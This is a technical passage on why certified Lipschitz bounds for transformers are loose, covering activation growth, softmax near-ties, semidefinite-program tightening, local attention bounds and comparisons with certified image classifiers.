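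A loose bound weakens the safety guarantee. If the certified bound is 100 times the true Lipschitz constant, the largest input shift guaranteed to be safe is one hundredth of what the true constant would allow.

### Bracketing the true constant

ReLU either passes or blocks each entry, so the two-layer example had four cases to check. A network with 256 ReLU units can have up to 2^256 cases, or about 10^77. Many of them never occur, but finding the ones that do is also hard. Castin, Ablin and Peyré note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) that estimating the Lipschitz constant of such a network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every network. Transformers with GeLU have no finite list of cases to check.

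A lower bound is much easier to find, because any two different inputs provide one. If the inputs differ by 0.01 and the outputs by 0.5, the true constant is at least 50. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), a plot for an ordinary image classifier shows the top score's lead over the next-highest score falling from 10.2 to 0 when one image changes by about 0.07, an average rate of about 146. With changes measured by Euclidean distance, the lead can change at most √2 times as fast as the scores, so this classifier's true constant is at least about 103.

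For a transformer, a search for the most damaging small shift could work like this:

1. Choose a text, a position in it, and a random direction for the scores at that position to move in.
2. Compute the gradient of that movement with respect to every token's embedding.
3. Shift each embedding along its own gradient, with the same small RMS norm for every token.
4. Measure how the scores move, use that movement as the new direction, and repeat.

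In every round of the search, the change in the scores divided by the size of the shift is a lower bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, apart from numerical error. The search can then change the starting embeddings to look for a point where the scores are more sensitive.

Newhouse and colleagues report no such measurement for their transformers, and they ran adversarial attacks only on the two image classifiers. The test could start with the Shakespeare transformer released in *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*.

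However, there is a limit to how loose the bound can be for the model with a cap of 1. If every norm is 1 and attention is treated as a single head, the direct path at each residual connection keeps 23/24 of a shift, and the block can cancel at most another 1/24. At least 22/24 of the shift therefore survives each connection, and at least (22/24)^24, or about 12%, survives all 24.

Since no shift can vanish, some small shift in the embeddings must reach the output matrix along the direction that the matrix stretches most. The final logit scale is 8, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least 8 × 0.124, or about 1. The certified bound for this case is 8, which is at most about eight times the true constant.

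The same argument fails at a cap of 16, because a block's contribution can then be more than ten times as large as the shift on the direct path, enough to cancel it.

### What small activations show

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that their large bounds may be loose because the activations they observed were small. The table compares those activations with the limits from the hand calculation, which puts every norm at the cap:

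| Model | Reported Lipschitz bound | Calculated limit on RMS norm | Largest entry observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalization | 10^134 | 3 × 10^9 | 103 |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalization | 10^264 | 10^20 | 160 |

A vector's RMS norm can't exceed its largest entry, so no recorded vector in the model with a cap of 16 had an RMS norm above 160. The calculated limit is about 10^18 times larger. Even if other text produced activations a million times larger than this batch, the limit would still be very loose.

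The largest entries don't increase with the Lipschitz bounds either. The soft-cap model with a cap of 8 has a bound of 10^110 and a largest entry of 292. The model with a cap of 16 has a bound 10^154 times larger, but its largest entry is only 160.

Small activations don't prove low sensitivity, though. The function sin(1,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but near x = 0 it changes 1,000 times as fast as x. A transformer can behave similarly when two tokens have nearly equal attention scores. A tiny shift may then switch attention from one to the other, and the output can change abruptly while staying small.

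Activation sizes can only give a lower bound on sensitivity. A network without bias terms maps zero to zero, so its Lipschitz constant is at least its output norm divided by its input norm. Suppose the entry of 160 came from an MLP's hidden layer with 3,072 entries, a typical width for a model of this size. That vector's RMS norm would be at least 160/√3,072, or about 2.9. The embeddings have norms of at most 1, so if the model has no bias terms, the true constant for the part of the network up to that layer would be at least that large. This would rule out almost none of the range up to 10^264.

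### The same formula with smaller activations

The Lipschitz calculation uses the activation limit in every attention block, so replacing that limit with a smaller number shows how much of the bound comes from activation growth. At a cap of 16, with every matrix norm at the cap and leaving out the output layer, the totals are:

| Assumption about the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| They grow as fast as the weight norms allow | 10^274 |
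| Token vectors entering each block have norms of at most 160 | 10^107 |
| Queries, keys and values also have norms of at most 160 | 10^78 |
| Token vectors entering each block have norms of at most 1 | 10^54 |

The observed maximum supports the row with 10^107 if the group recorded the vectors entering each block. If they also recorded the queries, keys and values, it supports the row with 10^78. The last row is more optimistic than the data justify, because a vector with an entry of 160 can have an RMS norm well above 1.

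Even the most optimistic row leaves a factor of about 180 per residual connection that smaller activations alone can't explain. That factor must come from other slack in the calculation, real sensitivity, or both.

The smaller totals also don't replace the certificate, because they apply only near inputs whose activations are known to be small. If a particular text keeps the norms entering every block at or below 1, a bound of roughly 10^54 holds for small shifts around that text. But the proof must also show that the shift itself doesn't make the activations grow, and it can do this only for shifts of around 10^−54 or less, which are far too small to be useful.

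### Where the slack comes from

The largest source of looseness is the worst-case growth of activations. Activations could reach the limit of 10^20 only if every block stretched its input as much as its weights allow and returned a vector pointing the same way as the direct path, 24 times in a row for the same token vector. No activations in the observed batch came close to that limit.

The calculation also assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. How much this overstates the sensitivity depends on the singular values. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix with ten singular values of 16 and the rest equal to 1 has a norm of 16, but it stretches a random vector by a factor of only about 2. If every matrix in the network stretched vectors by a factor of 2, the formula with activations of norm 1 would give about 1,400 instead of 10^54.

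That figure describes random shifts, and trained layers aren't random. Training adjusts neighboring layers together, so they may line up in some directions. Muon also spreads its updates over all directions. If it left every singular value at 16, the matrix would stretch every shift by the full 16. The paper doesn't give the singular values of the large models, so the size of this slack is unknown.

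The MLP calculation also uses GeLU's steepest slope, which is 1 after rescaling, for every entry. The actual slope is 0.44 for an entry near zero and almost 0 for a large negative entry.

Softmax loosens the bound because it responds most steeply only when scores are close. If two tokens each get half the attention, a small change in the gap between their scores shifts attention weight from one to the other by about a quarter of that change. If the split is 99% to 1%, the same change shifts about 1/25 as much weight.

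The effect is much stronger when activations are large. In the earlier example from Kim and colleagues, the tokens were 0, s and −s. With s = 100, all three scores are equal at the starting point, and a small change in the first token changes the first output by about 6,700 times as much. Once the first token has moved to 0.1, the scores are about 0, 10 and −10, and this factor has fallen to about 0.46.

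Castin and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the number of tokens stays fixed while the tokens become very large, attention's local sensitivity almost always stops growing with their size. The exceptions have measure zero, so a randomly chosen arrangement has zero probability of being one. A certificate must also cover near-ties, so its bound on attention's sensitivity has to grow with the square of the activation norm.

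The smallest source of slack is at the residual connections, where the shifts on the two paths are added as if they pointed the same way. If they were perpendicular at all 12 MLP blocks, the bound at a cap of 16 would fall by a factor of less than 3. Perpendicular shifts at the attention blocks would barely change it, because the shift through the block is much larger than the shift on the direct path. This slack matters more at a cap of 1, where perpendicular shifts at all 24 connections would lower the bound from 8 to about 2.9.

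These sources of looseness overlap, so one can't measure each separately and multiply the results. For example, layers that don't line up also keep activations small, which lowers the bound on attention.

### The change from the thesis to the paper

The bounds in Newhouse's thesis and the July paper, 10^274 and 10^264, differ by a factor of 10^10. A factor of only 2.6 at each of 24 residual connections would produce that gap, so small choices in the calculation can change the reported bound by many orders of magnitude without any change in the model.

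It is unclear whether the group retrained the models or only recalculated their bounds. The thesis abstract doesn't explain the calculation, and matching accuracies don't prove that the weights are the same. The numbers are fairly consistent with a change in the scale of the attention scores.

If attention divided its scores by √128 instead of 128, the theorem's bound on attention would rise from 1 to 11.3 with every norm at 1. Each attention connection would then multiply the model's total bound by (23 + 11.3)/24 = 1.43, and 12 of them would multiply it by 73. With a final logit scale of 8, the total would be about 580, close to the 600 that the thesis gives for the model with 21% accuracy. (Keeping the three terms in the theorem's proof separate gives the earlier figure of about 170.) At a cap of 16, the same change would raise the bound by between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude, while the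 thesis and the paper differ by ten.

The match may be a coincidence, or the thesis may have used the caps while the paper used the measured norms. The second explanation would fit the 10^274 figure but not the 600. Comparing the code and training logs behind each set of figures should resolve this.

### Tighter calculations for ReLU and GeLU layers

Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounds to future work and pointed to a 2019 method by Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues. That method treats the layers together and uses a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a certain quadratic expression must never be negative.

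The two-layer ReLU network shows how this works. Let Δx be a shift in the input, WΔx the resulting shift before ReLU, and Δa the shift after it. ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so each entry of Δa has the same sign as the matching entry of WΔx and is no larger. For every entry i, this means

Δa_i × ((WΔx)_i − Δa_i) ≥ 0

The method looks for nonnegative multipliers for these inequalities that prove the smallest possible bound. Here the best multiplier is 10 for both entries. Write x₁ and x₂ for the components of Δx along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a₁ and a₂ for those of Δa. The first matrix stretches the two directions by 3 and 1, and the second stretches them by 1 and 3. The squared length of the output shift is therefore a₁² + 9a₂². To prove a bound of 5, consider

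25(x₁² + x₂²) − (a₁² + 9a₂²) − 10[a₁(3x₁ − a₁) + a₂(x₂ − a₂)]

which simplifies to

(5x₁ − 3a₁)² + (5x₂ − a₂)²

This is never negative, and neither is the term in square brackets, because it is the sum of the two ReLU inequalities. The squared output shift is therefore at most 25 times the squared input shift, so the network has a Lipschitz bound of 5. This equals the true constant, whereas multiplying the norms gave a bound of 9.

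The method isn't always exact, and it takes a lot of computation for large networks. For an MLP block with 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, the constraint involves a 3,840 × 3,840 matrix and 3,072 multipliers. Attention has to be handled differently, because it multiplies parts of its input together instead of applying a function with limited slope to each entry.

Tightening only the MLP blocks could also tighten the bound on attention, because attention would receive smaller inputs. Suppose the method halved the bound of every MLP block in the model with a cap of 16. If those blocks have no bias terms, their activation limits would fall as well. The hand-calculated total would then drop from 10^274 to about 10^242, mostly through the effect on attention, but it would still be useless as a guarantee.

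### Local bounds for attention

A local bound covers only inputs in a chosen region, so it can avoid some of the worst cases. Castin and colleagues bounded attention for n tokens whose Euclidean lengths are at most R:

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices with the usual division by the square root of the query width. For long tokens, the bound grows in proportion to R²√n. They also proved that √n growth can actually occur, up to an extremely large number of tokens.

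On real text, the local sensitivity of attention in two pretrained language models, BERT and GPT-2, grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the text length, compared with √n in the worst case. At those rates, a text 16 times as long would have twice the sensitivity, rather than four times. Inputs built to be difficult did produce growth close to √n, so ordinary text does differ from the worst case.

These results use the Euclidean norm, which combines the shifts at all positions, so they can't simply replace the theorem for the 2025 transformers. If all n positions attend only to the same token and that token shifts by 1, each output shifts by 1 and the Euclidean norm of the total shift is √n. In the max-token norm, the output shift is still 1.

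*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a local bound that depends on the attention weights. It derives the bound from an exact expression for the steepest response of softmax at given scores, so the bound can be smaller when attention is far from a tie. The paper also adds a training penalty, JaSMin, which lowers this response to make the transformer more robust.

However, a local bound can certify a prediction only if it holds for every shift up to the promised size. Measuring the attention weights for the original text isn't enough, because a shift might bring two scores closer together. In a deep transformer, the proof must also limit how far each layer's scores can move, which brings back much of the growth that the local bound was supposed to avoid.

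### Why certificates work better for images

Some image classifiers are designed to avoid most of the slack. Brau and colleagues describe LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture by Kai Hu and colleagues that extends Lipschitz certificates to models with a billion parameters. It does not use attention. One of its layers multiplies the features at each location by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some features to neighboring locations, and multiplies by the transpose of R. Each step preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, because R is orthogonal and the shift only rearranges entries.

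The bound of 1 for this layer is therefore exact. The product of many such bounds is still 1, and successive layers don't have to share a special direction to reach it. LipNeXt's optimizer keeps R orthogonal throughout training, much as manifold Muon does. Other parts of the network, such as an activation function that shortens vectors, can still make the overall bound loose.

*LipShiFT* takes a related approach with a shift-based vision transformer. According to its abstract, tight Lipschitz bounds for transformers are hard to derive, and training for large certified margins strongly restricts the weights.

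Researchers also train certified image classifiers to produce a large lead for the correct class, because a small Lipschitz bound protects very little when the lead is tiny. One common loss subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that score has to exceed the others by more than that amount. Extra data also helps. According to Brau and colleagues, generated images have raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and doubling the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10. The 2025 language models were not trained for larger leads in a comparable way.

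As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. This fits the 2025 results, in which large models achieved a modest bound or competitive accuracy, but not both.

Even for image models, a calculation error can make a bound smaller than the true constant, which puts the looseness ratio below 1 and invalidates the certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a case where flaws in a certifier's code led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%.

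Power iteration carries the same risk, because it approaches a matrix's norm from below. Gram iteration approaches it from above by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. For the introduction's matrix W, with singular values 3 and 1, the square root of the sum of the squared entries gives a first estimate of 3.16. Doing the same calculation on WᵀW and taking a second square root gives 3.009, and another round gives 3.00006. Apart from rounding errors, every estimate is safe to use in a certificate because none is below the true norm of 3.

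Distance also has to be measured differently for text. An image can look the same after a small change to every pixel, but changing text means inserting, deleting or replacing pieces of it. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds how much each layer's output can change for a given number of these edits. Its certificates give the number of edits a prediction can withstand, which is easier to interpret than a shift in embedding space.
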